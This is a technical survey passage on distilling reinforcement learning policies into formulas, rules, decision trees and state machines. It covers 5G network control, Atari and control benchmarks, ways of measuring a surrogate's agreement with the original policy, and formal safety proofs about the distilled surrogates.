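In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) use both formulas and logical rules to control 5G networks. Their system, DeRAN, handles two tasks. In slicing, a controller divides a cell's radio capacity among three classes of traffic: fast data, messages that tolerate little delay, and small transmissions from many devices. In handover, it decides whether a phone between two cells should stay with its current cell or switch.

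DeRAN first condenses the many technical measurements that the original policies receive into a few concepts, four for slicing and five for handover. Engineers name these concepts in advance and decide which measurements belong to each. "Target-cell load", for instance, depends only on two measurements of how much of that cell's capacity is in use. For each concept, a small network turns the measurements into a value between 0 and 1. These networks are trained together so that a weighted sum of the concept values reproduces the original policy's outputs as closely as possible.

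The engineers name the concepts, but training determines their values. Lu and colleagues check that the names fit the values by testing how strongly each measurement affects its concept. They conclude that "stress" on urgent traffic rises with the error rate, as it should. But elsewhere they list the same measurement as a delay, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

DeRAN then distils each dimension of the action separately, because a joint search over all of them would be too large. For slicing, it uses the formula generator from deep symbolic policy, but it scores each formula by how closely it matches the original policy and not by return. The formula for urgent traffic is

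z = 1.74 s + 1.26 s² + 0.62 s·l − 0.74 q,

where s is the stress on urgent traffic, l the load on the slices and q the quality of the radio channel. The squared term makes the share of capacity grow faster as stress rises.

For handover, DeRAN trains weighted rules in the style of NUDGE. It fits the weights to the original policy's preferences, whereas NUDGE trains them on reward. It then keeps the strongest rules and drops the weights:

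```
if target signal − current signal > 0.12
   and target load < 0.47:                    switch
else if current signal < 0.32
   and target signal > 0.58:                  switch
else if service degradation > 0.50
   and target signal > 0.63
   and target load < 0.42:                    switch
else:                                         stay
```

In the second test, the target's signal is better by at least 0.26, so the first test would already have applied unless the target cell was busy. The second test therefore moves phones off a very weak cell even if the other one is crowded. The third test matters only when the current signal is above 0.51, because otherwise the first would have applied. It covers phones that have a good signal but poor service.

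Because the three formulas are distilled separately, their combined allocations may exceed the available capacity. A two-stage shield addresses this. The first stage applies fixed corrections, such as scaling the shares so that they add up to the whole. In the second stage, a small network estimates the risk that the action will lead to poor service. If the risk is too high, the shield substitutes an action that worked earlier in a similar situation.

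Lu and colleagues ran DeRAN on live equipment, but not on an operator's network. Their testbed was an indoor 5G network with several cells, commercial radio units and 14 smartphones, and software generated the traffic. Each policy made 10,000 decisions in each of five runs. The table gives the reward as a percentage of the original policy's, and the number of symbols in the distilled policy:

| Version | Slicing: reward | Slicing: symbols | Handover: reward | Handover: symbols |
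|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.2% | 56 | 87.1% | 26 |
| Small neural network in place of formulas or rules | 86.8% | 3,217 | 86.8% | 2,105 |
| Raw measurements in place of concepts | 58.3% | 78 | 54.3% | 44 |
| No shield | 62.2% | 56 | 80.5% | 26 |

The second row helps show where the losses come from. In slicing, a neural network that gets only the four concepts still loses 13 points, so the concepts probably leave out something the original policy uses. The formulas lose another nine points. In handover, the rules do as well as a neural network with the same concepts, so the whole loss seems to come from the concepts.

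The shield accounts for 16 of the 78 points in slicing, so the formulas are only part of the controller. It also makes the controller behave differently from the original policy. Phones missed their speed targets 3.6% of the time under DeRAN and 7.4% under the original. An operator may welcome that difference, but it makes DeRAN's testbed results weak evidence of how closely the formulas follow the network. Lu and colleagues measured reward, service quality, speed and size, but did not report how often the two policies chose the same action.

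### Language models as programmers

Large language models write code well, but much of the recent work uses them to write policies directly rather than to turn trained networks into programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists several such systems, including Voyager, which keeps writing and improving small programs that each serve as a reusable skill, and RL-GPT, which refines its code using reward. *Program Distillation* (2026) does use a teacher, a language model whose reasoning it turns into standalone programs for control tasks. These programs may be good controllers, but they do not describe a separately trained control network.

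Kohler and colleagues convert distilled policies of different kinds into a common programming language to compare their readability. The conversion is mechanical and leaves the actions unchanged, so any disagreement with the original network comes from the distillation. A language model that translated such a network, however, could produce tidy, well-commented code that acts differently from it, and the comments would make the error harder to notice. One would have to test the program against the network on many states, as with any other surrogate.

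### State machines for policies with memory

A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Some policies therefore use a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each step the network updates this memory using the latest image, and the memory determines the action. A tree or formula fitted to single frames cannot represent this dependence on earlier frames.

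Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn such a network into a Moore machine. This is a diagram with a limited number of states, each with a fixed action, and arrows that show which state follows after each kind of observation. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each image.
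2. Train two further networks, one for the memory and one for the image features. Each compresses its input into a code made up only of the values −1, 0 and 1, and then reconstructs the input from the code.
3. Insert both into the original network, so that everything has to pass through the codes. If the behaviour suffers, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the combined network again. Each distinct memory code becomes a state and each distinct image code becomes an observation symbol. Draw an arrow for every transition that occurs.
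5. Minimise the machine by merging states that have the same action and lead to equivalent states after every observation. Merge observations that always have the same effect.

A memory code with 64 three-valued entries could take 3⁶⁴ values, but only about 380 occurred in Pong. The inserted networks compress the original network's memory, so the state machine before minimisation reflects that network's internal workings more closely than a surrogate fitted only to its inputs and actions.

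Koul and colleagues first tried the procedure on small artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine, and it recovered that machine in most cases. They then applied it to six Atari games without randomness. These are the results for one setting per game:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before → after minimising | Observation symbols before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
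| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 → 24 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 → 6 | 1,921 → 27 |

The Freeway and Bowling machines have only one observation symbol, so the policies ignore the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy plays a fixed opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play. In the Pong machine, the observation alone determines the next state, so the policy appears to react to the screen without needing memory.

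In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network did this but the machine did not, so the game timed out and the machine lost points. The compression had reconstructed such rare moments poorly because they made up very little of its training data. Pruning a decision tree can similarly remove a rarely used branch.

### What minimising hides

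Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the minimal state machine is often hard to understand, because minimising merges any logically equivalent states, even from different moments of the game. The paper shows four frames of Pong that look unrelated to a person but lead to the same state of the minimal machine.

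They therefore start from the large machine and simplify only the drawing. A long chain of states without branches becomes a single arrow, and parallel arrows between two states become one. The states that remain are decision points, where the next step depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

A state machine for Pong had just one branching point, which it reached once per round and which led to three possible loops of actions. The frames that led to different loops were almost identical, but they differed in the ball's exact starting position, which varies slightly between odd and even rounds. To test whether this difference mattered, Danesh and colleagues removed the least used branches one at a time, sent the machine down the most common branch instead, and checked the score. With only one loop left, the machine still won 21–0.

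The same happened in all seven Atari games they studied. One Space Invaders machine still scored 1,820 after pruning removed all 102 of its decision points. A machine without decision points plays a fixed sequence of actions, whatever is on the screen. In Pong, the policy had seemed to need only the current screen, judging by its minimal machine, yet the pruned machine gets the same score using only memory. Both are possible because the game has no randomness, so the number of steps played determines what is on the screen, and actions can be chosen from either one.

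The pruned machine differs from the original policy, which does take different branches on different observations. The pruning shows only that those branches make no difference to the score in this version of the game. Danesh and colleagues describe them as artifacts of training. They also point out that highlighting the parts of the image that influence the network would have misled people here, because the ball and the paddles did influence its choice, but this made no difference to the score.

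Tasks with random starting positions gave a different picture:

| Task | Original machine: states, decision points, score | After pruning: states, decision points, score |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 7, 6, 500 | 4, 2, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12, 9, −77.1 | 4, 2, −80.7 |
| LunarLander | 1,426, 195, 180.4 | 1,387, 184, 172.2 |

The small machines are easy to follow. The cart-pole machine pushes left until the pole's angular velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. In Acrobot, where a motor has to swing up a two-part arm, the machine alternates between the two directions of torque, switching when a joint's velocity changes sign. The LunarLander machine hardly shrinks, because the policy uses its observations throughout the descent. The minimal machine has only 41 states and scores 165, but it also merges unrelated situations.

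When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different episodes passed through largely different states and the machines became too large to analyse. They suggest that the compression may be too crude, or that the networks may have stored many fixed action sequences and pick whichever best fits the current screen.

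## How often surrogates act as the original does

DeRAN earned 78% of the original policy's reward when dividing up radio capacity, but it is not known how often the two policies made the same decision. Many distillation studies don't report this agreement rate, because operators care about reward. Explaining the original policy requires the agreement rate too, which can vary greatly depending on which states are compared and what counts as a disagreement.

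### Choosing the states

Papers most often compare the surrogate with the original on states the original visits. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* holds back 20,000 recorded decisions from the fitting and counts how often the tree picks the same action as the original network. This agreement rate estimates how well someone reading the tree could predict the network's actions in normal operation. It is weak evidence about emergencies, because a competent policy rarely gets into them.

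When measured on the states the surrogate visits, the figure estimates how often the original would have acted differently, which is the ε in the bound uTε. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils its trees with DAgger, which already collects these states and the original's actions in them.

A third source is the replay buffer, the stored experience from which some algorithms learn. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) fits its formulas to states from this buffer. The buffer includes poor episodes from early in training, so it covers more mistakes than the finished policy's episodes do, in proportions that depend on how training went.

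Wang and colleagues used random inputs for their simulated grazing agents. An advantage of random inputs is that the actions can come from any source, including a formula the researcher already knows. The researcher can therefore give a distillation method only the known formula's actions and measure how often the formula it produces gives the same actions. This tests the method well, but random inputs may be nothing like the states an agent encounters.

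*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to measure fidelity systematically. It compared the actions of decision trees with those of the original network on a regular grid of states. For Mountain Car, the grid divided position and velocity into 100 steps each. Deeper trees agreed with the network more often, and trees with seven or more levels matched or slightly exceeded the network's return.

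On cart-pole the grid worked less well. For one type of tree, agreement on the grid had no clear relation to return. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that good controllers may rarely encounter many of the grid's states. The grid had ten values for each of the four features. Its cart positions covered the whole track, but its velocities ran only from −0.05 to 0.05, while a single push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.3. The grid therefore left out many states that any controller passes through, and included states with the cart at the edge of the track and the pole about to fall.

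Images can't be sampled on a grid, so in a car-racing game the researchers held back a tenth of the recorded frames for testing. Some surrogates that agreed with the network on up to about 60% of these frames could barely drive. Trees with at least 16 levels agreed almost perfectly on single tracks and drove as well as the network. But the test was easier than it sounds, because the car always started from the same point and the held-back frames came at random from the same ten episodes as the training frames. The training data therefore probably contained a near-copy of each held-back frame.

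### Defining a disagreement

An invented example compares two surrogates for the pendulum with the original in 100 states. Surrogate A's torque is always 0.2 higher than the original's. Surrogate B's torque matches the original's in 98 states, but in the other two, where the rod is about to fall, it applies full torque in the wrong direction, an error of 4. In this example, each of A's errors lowers the return by 0.01, and each of B's lowers it by 100.

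| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Same torque, to the nearest 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| Average gap | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average squared gap | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Total return lost by the errors | 1 | 200 |

B does better on exact matching and the average gap, while A does better on the squared gap and the lost return. Squaring makes a few large errors count for more than many small ones, which suits this example because B's large errors happen to be the ones that reduce the return. A large error can also be harmless, for instance when the rod will fall whatever the motor does.

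Weighting disagreements by lost return avoids that problem, but it requires the original's Q-function. It can also favour a surrogate that behaves quite differently from the original, such as the one that always went right on the 19-state chain. It is better understood as a measure of how much the disagreements matter than of how many there are.

The distance between two actions is meaningless when the actions are only numbered options. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. Qian and colleagues fitted a linear regression to these numbers and rounded its output. If the inputs don't separate cases where 1 is right from cases where 3 is right, such a regression outputs a number near 2, which fires the main engine. They call this approach ill-posed, and it produced their weakest surrogate in most settings.

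Dahlin and colleagues also compared returns instead of actions. They ran the surrogate and the network from the same starting states and took the root-mean-square difference between their returns, divided by the largest return in absolute value. On Mountain Car, this measure predicted the surrogates' performance less well than plain agreement did. It also cannot distinguish two policies that reach the same return in different ways.

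### What 97% agreement means over an episode

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original in 97% of states, and an episode lasts 200 steps. On average there are six disagreements per episode. If each step were independent of the others, the share of episodes without any disagreement would be

0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. A surrogate that sounds almost perfect would differ from the original somewhere in nearly every episode.

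Real disagreements are not independent. The state usually changes little between steps, so a surrogate that is wrong at one step is often wrong at the next. Errors also cluster near the borders between actions. If the original switches from "left" to "right" at one angle and the surrogate at a slightly different one, they disagree only between the two angles, and they keep disagreeing for as long as the rod stays there. When the surrogate is in control, compounding makes these runs of errors longer.

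The same 97% is compatible with very different episodes:

| Pattern of disagreements (six per episode on average) | Episodes without any |
|---|---|
| Independent at every step | 0.2% |
| Runs of about ten steps that start at random | 52% |
| Confined to 3% of episodes, which disagree throughout | 97% |
| Six steps during the swing-up in every episode | 0% |

Clustering therefore raises the share of clean episodes if the difficult situations are rare, and lowers it if every episode passes through the same difficult situation. If both policies are deterministic, this share is the same whichever one is in control. Both produce the same sequence of states until they first disagree, so an episode that is clean under one is also clean under the other.

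Clustering also affects how much damage the errors do. Six wrong torques in a row can push the rod past the point of recovery, whereas six isolated ones leave the policy time to correct each. But a run of errors near a border may do little harm, because the Q-values of the two actions are often nearly equal there. The bound uTε holds in either case, because it adds up expected disagreements without assuming that they are independent.

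Agreement figures are less precise than they look when the tested states are clustered in episodes. With 20,000 independent states, a measured agreement of 97% would have a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. But if the states come from 200 episodes of 100 steps, and the policies either agree or disagree throughout each episode, the margin is about 2.4 points, the same as for 200 independent states.

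### Training for fidelity

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that explanations extracted from policies often don't match what the agent does. Li and colleagues likewise argue that earlier work studied how well surrogates preserve performance but neglected fidelity. Their method, Symbolic Policy Interpretable Distillation (SPID), uses symbolic regression to turn a network into equations. It collects data with GM-DAgger, a version of DAgger whose loss is a geometric mean.

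A geometric mean multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. When the numbers are a surrogate's errors in different states, it puts less weight on rare large errors than the ordinary mean does. For errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 4, the ordinary mean is 1.34 and the geometric mean is 0.07. Halving one of the small errors lowers the geometric mean exactly as much as halving the large one, so a surrogate can score well by copying the original very closely in many states, even if it fails badly in a few.

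If the numbers are instead two scores, one for fidelity and one for performance, the geometric mean discourages neglecting either. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same ordinary mean as two scores of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.3 rather than 0.5. Combining two losses this way has the opposite effect, because a loss close to zero can make the result small even when the other loss is large.

Li and colleagues tested SPID in six environments with networks from five reinforcement learning algorithms, and report that it preserved performance and fidelity better than the alternatives. The breadth of the test strengthens the result, since many distillation studies use only one or two algorithms. But the result depends on how they measured fidelity. A surrogate trained with a loss that tolerates rare large errors could agree with the original policy more on average than in the states where errors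 matter most.

### From SILVER to ReShap

In an earlier paper, *From Explainability to Interpretability*, the same three researchers (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) tried to locate a policy's decision boundaries directly. They start from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, and use them to divide credit for the policy's action among the features of a state.

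Suppose a policy outputs −1 for left and +1 for right, with an average of 0, and outputs +1 in the current state. We would expect an output of 0.6 if we knew only the pole's angle, and 0.2 if we knew only its angular velocity. The angle adds 0.6 if we learn it first and 0.8 if we learn it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.7. The angular velocity gets the remaining 0.3.

Their method, SILVER, uses these values as follows:

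1. Run the trained policy and compute the Shapley values of all features in each state it visits.
2. Group the states by their Shapley values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. Find the states whose values lie about equally far from the centres of two clusters. These are the boundary points, where the policy is supposed to be equally likely to choose either action.
4. Fit a linear formula to the boundary points and use it as the border between the two actions.

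For one cart-pole network, the border was

0.5x + 0.687v + 1.09θ + ω + 0.018 = 0,

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. Li and colleagues report that such formulas performed about as well as the networks on cart-pole and Mountain Car, with more stable results.

The third step has a weakness. A state's Shapley values add up to the policy's output minus its average output. If a policy always picks one of two actions, this sum can take only two values, so the sum alone identifies the action. A state can therefore lie midway between the two cluster centres even though the policy is not indifferent there.

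With more actions, even the label of a boundary point becomes unclear, because a state between two clusters may belong to a third. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) therefore labeled each boundary point with the action the original policy takes there. They applied this method to two Atari games, using a network to condense the screen into 16 numbers. RoadRunner's 18 actions form 153 pairs. Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions form only 36, each with one boundary point, so its surrogates learned from just 36 states, although the researchers had recorded 1,000 episodes.

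ReShap, the next version, drops the boundary points and fits its surrogates to every state the original visited. This makes it ordinary behaviour cloning, with Shapley values as a commentary on which features matter. Agreement and return pointed in opposite directions for its LunarLander surrogates, and the same had happened with surrogates fitted to boundary points:

| Game and original | Surrogate | Same action | Performance relative to the original |
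|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Noticeably worse |
| RoadRunner, DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly better |

The RoadRunner tree plays slightly better than the original network but disagrees with it almost half the time, so it is usable for playing the game but describes the network poorly. The formula for the agreement score averages over a set of states without specifying which policy visits them, and because these two policies differ so much, that choice could change the score a lot.

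A perfect score can also be uninformative if the original always chooses the same action. In the ReShap study, one Ms. Pac-Man agent did so in all 173,506 recorded states, and its surrogate tree was a single leaf. Qian and colleagues rightly treat such agents as uninformative. The problem is milder when a policy chooses one action 90% of the time, but a surrogate that always outputs that action still scores 90%. An agreement figure is therefore easier to judge when reported with how often the original chooses its most common action.

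When fitted to all visited states, the trees matched the original policy's return almost exactly in Ms. Pac-Man for both PPO and DQN. In RoadRunner, they achieved 102.7% of the original's return for PPO and 98.9% for DQN. The trees are still hard to interpret, because a test such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" refers to a number that a network computed from the image.

Qian and colleagues also compared the two methods on cart-pole, where they performed similarly but produced different formulas. For the PPO network, SILVER gives the pole's angle the same weight as its angular velocity, while ReShap gives the angle 6.5 times the weight of the angular velocity. The SILVER coefficients are the ones Li and colleagues had published, so the two formulas probably describe different networks. Either way, we can infer little from similar returns about where a policy's border lies.

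### Close copies that miss what makes the original good

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, objects to a common inference from fidelity: if a simple model closely matches a network's outputs, it must also capture what makes the network good. He tests this on regression, where the network predicts a number and the data contain the right answer. His linearity score,

λ(f) = 1 − (average squared gap between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's outputs),

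measures how well the best linear surrogate reproduces the network f. A score of 1 means a perfect copy.

On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92. The next figures are R², the share of variation in the actual costs that each model predicts:

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the actual costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.67 |

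The network outperforms the plain linear model by only 0.09. The surrogate misses 8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and that 8% can account for the entire advantage.

The surrogate does worse than the plain linear model, which is more surprising, and the gap of 0.11 looks suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, they could differ only by the part of the network's errors that a linear formula can predict. A gap that large would then mean that a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. This seems unlikely, so details of the fitting or testing probably explain some of the gap. The argument about the missing 8% does not depend on the gap.

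In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained the models on California house prices in middle-income areas, then tested them on richer and poorer areas. The surrogate copied the network equally well in the middle and richest groups, with fidelity of about 0.65 in both, but the network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle group to 0.93 in the richest. The surrogate's error rose only from 0.72 to 0.84, so it was less accurate than the network in the middle group but more accurate in the richest.

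Policies have no set of correct answers to be scored against, so the R² figures have no direct counterpart, and return has to replace accuracy. The central argument still applies, probably with more force, because a regression error affects one prediction, whereas a wrong action changes all the states that follow. A surrogate that disagrees with the original policy on a few actions can therefore lose most of the original's performance. *S-REINFORCE* (2023) uses the term "objective mismatch" for the same conflict in symbolic distillation, where training rewards imitation but evaluation measures performance.

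The plain linear model also has a rough counterpart, a readable policy trained directly on reward. On the pendulum, the trees that Marton and colleagues trained this way did far better than their distilled trees. Such a comparison can show that distillation failed to find a good simple controller, but not that the distilled tree describes the network badly, since a simple policy trained on reward may have little in common with the network.

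Eshbaugh's objection therefore counts against using a surrogate's rules to explain the original policy's success when the surrogate does not achieve that success itself, but not against using fidelity to find out what the policy usually does.

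## Formal proofs about individual surrogates

Agreement figures come from sampled states, so they can miss a rare state in which the surrogate acts disastrously. A formal proof covers every state in a stated region, sampled or not. Trees and short formulas suit such proofs because software can analyze their tests and sums exactly.

### Turning a tree into constraints

Suppose a cart sits at position x on a line, and a tree with two leaves moves it one unit per step: left if x ≥ 0 and right otherwise. Can a cart that starts between −1 and 1 be outside that range one step later? To find out, we give a solver four constraints:

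- −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
- if x₀ ≥ 0, then x₁ = x₀ − 1
- if x₀ < 0, then x₁ = x₀ + 1
- x₁ < −1 or x₁ > 1

The last constraint is satisfied only if the cart leaves the range. But if x₀ ≥ 0, then x₁ lies between −1 and 0, and if x₀ < 0, it lies between 0 and 1. The constraints therefore have no solution, which proves that the cart stays in range from all of the infinitely many starting positions. Because the cart ends the step in the range where it began, the argument also applies to every later step. If the cart moved 1.5 units at a time, the solver would return a counterexample, such as x₀ = 0.2 and x₁ = −1.3.

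Larger problems have the same form. Each leaf of a tree assigns a fixed action to the states that pass a set of threshold tests. If the laws of motion are piecewise linear, meaning linear within each of finitely many regions, every combination of leaf and region gives one "if … then" constraint with a linear equation. Repeating these constraints for each time step links the starting state to the final one. SMT solvers, which handle mixtures of logic and arithmetic, can check the result. The number of possible sequences of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so proofs rarely cover many steps.

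### A Pong tree that could lose

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they wrote a simplified game for *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, a wall replaces the opponent, and the policy moves an 8-unit-wide paddle along the bottom.

"The policy never loses" is a claim about an unlimited number of steps. The finite claim to prove instead is that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed never drops below 1, so 40 steps are enough for it to travel down and back up. The same argument applies again after each return, so a proof for 40 steps would cover any number of steps.

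The original network played perfectly in 50 test episodes of 250 steps, and so did a 31-node tree that VIPER distilled from it. But the solver returned a counterexample for the tree. If the ball starts near a side wall, the paddle can jitter back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problematic region. The other lengthens the paddle by one unit, so it reaches 4.5 units to each side. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

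One proof covers a game with a longer paddle and the other covers a policy with an added test, so neither applies to the original network. The network did not lose from the starting position where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether it loses from others.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

For cart-pole, they trained a network to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, then distilled it into a tree with VIPER. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the tree keeps the pole up for ten steps from every start with all four state variables between −0.05 and 0.05. The proof uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is good while the pole is nearly upright, and covers only ten steps of a 200-step episode.

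*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses reachability analysis to check further ahead. The method begins with a box containing all the starting states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, and moves each piece one step forward under its leaf's action. A moved piece is usually no longer a box, so the method encloses it in a slightly larger one and repeats the process. If no box ever touches the unsafe region, the tree is safe. If one does, the tree may really be unsafe, or the overlap may come only from enlarging the boxes.

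They distilled 21 trees with VIPER for the standard cart-pole task. Three earned nearly the full return, and the method proved all three safe for ten steps. It proved none of the 21 safe for 200 steps, and simulations from 100 million random starts found real failures in 20 of them. One of the three good trees failed from only 12 of those starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the problem.

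König and colleagues also use failures to improve trees trained with SYMPOL, by starting new training episodes a few steps before the failures occur. On Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. On cart-pole, the average proven horizon rose from 64 steps to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. Repairing a distilled tree this way would make it safer but could move it further from the policy it was meant to explain.

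### Stability and robustness

A pole that wobbles forever within the permitted range earns full reward, but stability requires the system to settle at the goal from every state in some region around it. The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the system moves.

Bastani and colleagues found that neither their cart-pole network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, although both had perfect scores. They therefore distilled a new tree, with a linear rule in each leaf, from a classical controller computed from the equations of motion. For this tree, an optimiser found a Lyapunov function in 3.9 seconds. The function proves that, under a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, the system settles from every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero.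 The proof covers only the linear rule in the leaf that contains the upright position, and no neural network was involved.

Robustness is easier to check because it does not depend on the dynamics. An action is robust up to ε in a given state if changing every feature by less than ε leaves the action the same. For a tree, ε is the smallest distance from the state to a leaf with a different action. For example, when the pole leans 0.03 radians to the right and rotates at −0.6 rad/s, the four-leaf cart-pole tree shown earlier pushes left. In the nearest state where it pushes right, the pole rotates at −0.4 rad/s, so the action is robust up to 0.2.

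For VIPER's 769-node Atari Pong tree, this calculation took less than three seconds per state. In five random states, ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Reluplex, a verification tool for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the same states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on a separate network they had trained on the tree's seven features, because the original network took images as input. The comparison also dates from 2018, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists newer tools, such as α,β-CROWN, that check a network's individual decisions directly, so speed is probably a weaker reason to distil than it was.

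### Drones that exchange messages

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal study five simulated drones searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets. Each drone sees only two cells ahead, and the drones coordinate through messages from a learned vocabulary of 128 symbols. The decision trees distilled from the policy network are 15 levels deep and contain roughly 1,800 tests per drone. They choose the same action as the network in 97.9% of held-out states when given 50 hand-made features, and in 78.2% when given only the raw observations.

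Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into input for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in systems with random elements. They checked 18 properties concerning safety, progress towards the targets, and cooperation. The trees met 16, including all five safety requirements. To see whether the results carry over, they also simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes:

| Property and requirement | Trees, computed | Networks, simulated |
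|---|---|---|
| Any collision (at most 1%) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation (at most 5%) | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum distance always kept (at least 95%) | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps (at least 50%) | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture (at least 75%) | 82.4% | 86.1% |

One result is inconsistent. The trees supposedly passed a requirement to capture at least three targets in at least 70% of episodes, yet they captured all targets in only 43.8%. These are the same event, because both cases had three targets and a limit of 200 steps.

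The computed probabilities are not strictly proofs about the trees. In the model, a leaf's action occurs with a probability estimated from data, 94% on average, and otherwise a different action occurs at random. A joint model of all the drones would be too large, so PRISM analyses two at a time, while the others move at random according to statistics from 1,000 recorded episodes. The sum of the collision probabilities of all pairs is a valid upper limit for the whole group only if each pair's probability is correct. For seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal put this sum at 0.41% and the worst-case estimation error at 1.68 percentage points. They state that the total remains below 1% even with this error, but the two figures add up to about 2.1%.

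The trees' fidelity is not enough to extend the results to the networks. If a tree and its network disagree in a share ε of states, the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most Hε, so the network's collision probability exceeds the tree's by at most Hε. Here the bound is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on the simulation instead. They found that only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which may explain why the safety figures match so well. However, the simulation would show that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide even if nobody had analysed the trees.

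### From the surrogate to the original

For continuous actions, one can bound how far the original's path strays from the surrogate's. Let f(s, a) be the next state after action a in state s, and make three assumptions:

- The two policies' actions differ by at most δ in every state.
- Changing the action by some amount changes the next state by at most M times that amount.
- If the original policy controls two copies of the system, the gap between their states grows by at most a factor L per step. This includes the effect of the policy's own reactions to the different states.

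Both policies start in the same state. Let e_t be the gap between their states after t steps. In the next step, the existing gap grows to at most L·e_t, and the difference between the actions adds at most Mδ:

e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + Mδ.

Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying this T times gives

e_T ≤ Mδ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = Mδ(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

for L other than 1. With L = 1.05, M = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.01 × (1.05^T − 1):

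| Steps | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 173 |

If the surrogate provably keeps a rod at least 0.05 radians from an unsafe angle for ten steps, the original policy is also safe for those ten steps. After 200 steps the bound is useless because it exceeds π, the largest possible difference between two angles. The bound stays small if the original policy brings nearby states closer together. With L = 0.95, the gap never exceeds 0.01, however long the episode.

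The hardest assumption to establish is that the bound δ holds in every state. Sampling can't establish it, and a formal check requires analysing the network, which distillation was supposed to avoid. Discrete actions such as "left" and "right" can't differ by a small amount, so with them a small δ means that the policies are identical.

A surrogate that closely matches the original policy on the original's own states may still perform poorly when it acts on its own. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks in which disturbances die out with or without the expert's control. Even there, a smooth, deterministic policy learned only from the expert's episodes can have an error that exceeds its error on the expert's states by a factor exponential in the episode's length. Their theorem does not cover methods like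 DAgger, which can query the expert in new states.

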